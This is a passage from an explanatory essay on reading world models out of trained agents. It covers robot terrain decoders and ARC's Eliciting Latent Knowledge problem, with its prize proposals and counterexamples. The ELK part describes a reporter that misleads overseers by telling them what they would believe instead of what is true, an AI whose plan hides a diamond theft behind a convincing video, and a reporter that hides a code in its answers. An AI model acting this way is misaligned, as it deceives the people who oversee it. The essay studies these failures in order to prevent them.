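Miki and colleagues could judge these pictures because they had built the obstacles and knew their shape. The robot's behaviour gives a second check. For instance, after touching the transparent block, it changed its gait as the decoded ground rose. But these are individual trials judged by eye, with no measured error for the decoded terrain. The robot also completed a 2.2 km mountain hike without falling, but that doesn't show whether the decoded terrain was accurate.

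If a real surface produces beliefs unlike any in the simulation, a decoder trained in simulation may give a wrong picture even though the controller still works, or the belief and the picture may both be wrong.

The picture can also hide uncertainty. At the edge of a narrow cliff, the height map has a gap because the robot can't see over the edge. The controller then acts as if the ground continues, and the robot may step off and fall. A decoder trained on squared error outputs one height for each point, so unseen ground can look as definite as ground the robot has stood on. Miki and colleagues suggest estimating the uncertainty explicitly so the robot could probe doubtful ground with a foot.

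In their robot, the decoder is used only for training and inspection. *Learning optimal gaits and styles for terrain-adaptive quadruped locomotion* (2026) makes the reconstruction part of the control system. A recurrent network estimates a height map from one forward-facing camera and the robot's own posture, and the controller uses this map in place of the true one from simulation. The map can still include terrain that has passed under the robot and out of view. The controller has no other map of the terrain, so we don't need an editing experiment to find out whether it receives the reconstruction.

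### When people have to supply the labels

For many questions there is no adequate simulator, so people have to supply the labels for training the decoder. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this training can fail even when the labels are correct. The problem is usually called ELK.

Christiano and his co-authors give the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and it carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one of them might let a thief replace the diamond with a perfect fake while the video still looks fine. To predict that video correctly, the model must represent the swap somewhere in its activations. They want to train a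 "reporter", a decoder that answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can label only the situations they understand. Two very different reporters fit such labels:

- The **direct translator** finds the diamond's location in the model's internal account and puts it into human terms.
- The **human simulator** takes the predicted video from the model and works out what a person would conclude from it.

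The direct translator and the human simulator both answer correctly whenever the labellers are right. They disagree when a perfect fake deceives the labellers, because the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel 100 of 10,000 training videos because of such a fake, the direct translator is marked wrong on those 100 and the human simulator on none, so training favours the human simulator even though its answers on those videos are false.

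The usual controls don't detect the human simulator. It does well on unseen videos labeled by the same people. It also fails when given a belief from another episode, as a genuine decoder should, because it reads the predicted video from the belief.

#### Why better labels may not be enough

An obvious improvement is to have one person tamper with the vault and provide the labels, while the reporter sees only what an observer would see. The foam block worked in a similar way, since the researchers knew something the sensors did not detect. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses a person could think of, and the tamperer uses number 9. An observer who checks only a few would miss it, so a reporter that imitates this observer would be wrong. A reporter that imitates a more careful person, who checks all 100, would be right, but it would still miss a weakness that depends on physics no human understands.

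AI assistants could help people learn that physics. Christiano and colleagues reply that, for some kinds of knowledge, training a network may be much more efficient than any science people could follow, so human understanding might not keep up without unreasonable resources. People could instead adopt whichever world model predicts best, but it might not contain anything recognisable as a diamond, and then they couldn't use it to answer the question.

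In these arguments, ARC rejects a method if it fails in any plausible case, because a method that works on today's systems might stop working on more capable ones. ARC doesn't claim that training would normally produce a human simulator. The model has already worked out what happened, so translating its account may be the easiest way to answer. This becomes less likely the more the model's internal concepts differ from human ones, because translation gets harder but imitating a person does not.

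#### Replies and counterexamples

In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, according to its *ELK prize results*. Most were meant to make the human simulator score worse in training than the direct translator. The table lists the main proposals with ARC's counterexamples.

| Proposal | How a bad reporter could still succeed |
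|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the model's activations even when the video looks the same | It uses the activations as random numbers to choose among situations a person would consider possible |
| Reward answers that help another AI with some task | It hides a code in its answers to questions about which people are unsure |
| Penalise answers that change sharply when the activations hardly change | The model may store facts like sentences, where adding "not" reverses the meaning, so the direct translator would be penalised too |
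| Penalise answers that draw on many activations | Predicting what a person will believe sometimes takes fewer activations than finding out what is true |
| Compress the activations so that the reporter can't tell what a person would believe | The best compression may itself rely on simulating a person |

The counterexamples vary in strength. The Alignment Research Center gave the first proposal only an honourable mention because a counterexample it already knew defeated the proposal. The harder version of the hidden code requires an additional pessimistic assumption about the world. For compression, it is unclear whether the bad strategy is computationally feasible.

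Another prize-winning proposal is to find the smallest change to the activations that turns the reporter's answer from "safe" to "gone", then run the rest of the model with that change and examine the consequences. This resembles the editing experiments with Othello-GPT. If the reporter is a human simulator, the smallest change might affect only the predicted video. But the test may be weakest in the case where people most need it, a theft hidden by a perfect fake, because such a theft has few consequences they could check.

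Burns, Ye and colleagues suggested in 2022 doing without labels by searching a language model's activations for a signal that gives a statement and its negation opposite answers. But consistency alone can't identify the direct translator, because what a person would believe can be just as consistent.

Recovering a world model from behaviour doesn't avoid the problem either, because the experimenter has to set goals in terms of true states. Richens and colleagues hope that their approach could help when an agent knows more about its environment than its supervisor does. But if people judge success from the video, the agent may learn to pursue "a diamond on camera", and its choices would reveal how to produce such videos, not what happens to the diamond.

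EleutherAI's overview *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (ELK) states that there is no surefire way to find out what a model believes, and that the most common approach is some version of asking it. The 2026 experiments with FloWM and in ALFWorld do not solve ELK, because a simulator supplied the truth in both, and neither tests a reporter on facts that its human labellers would get wrong.
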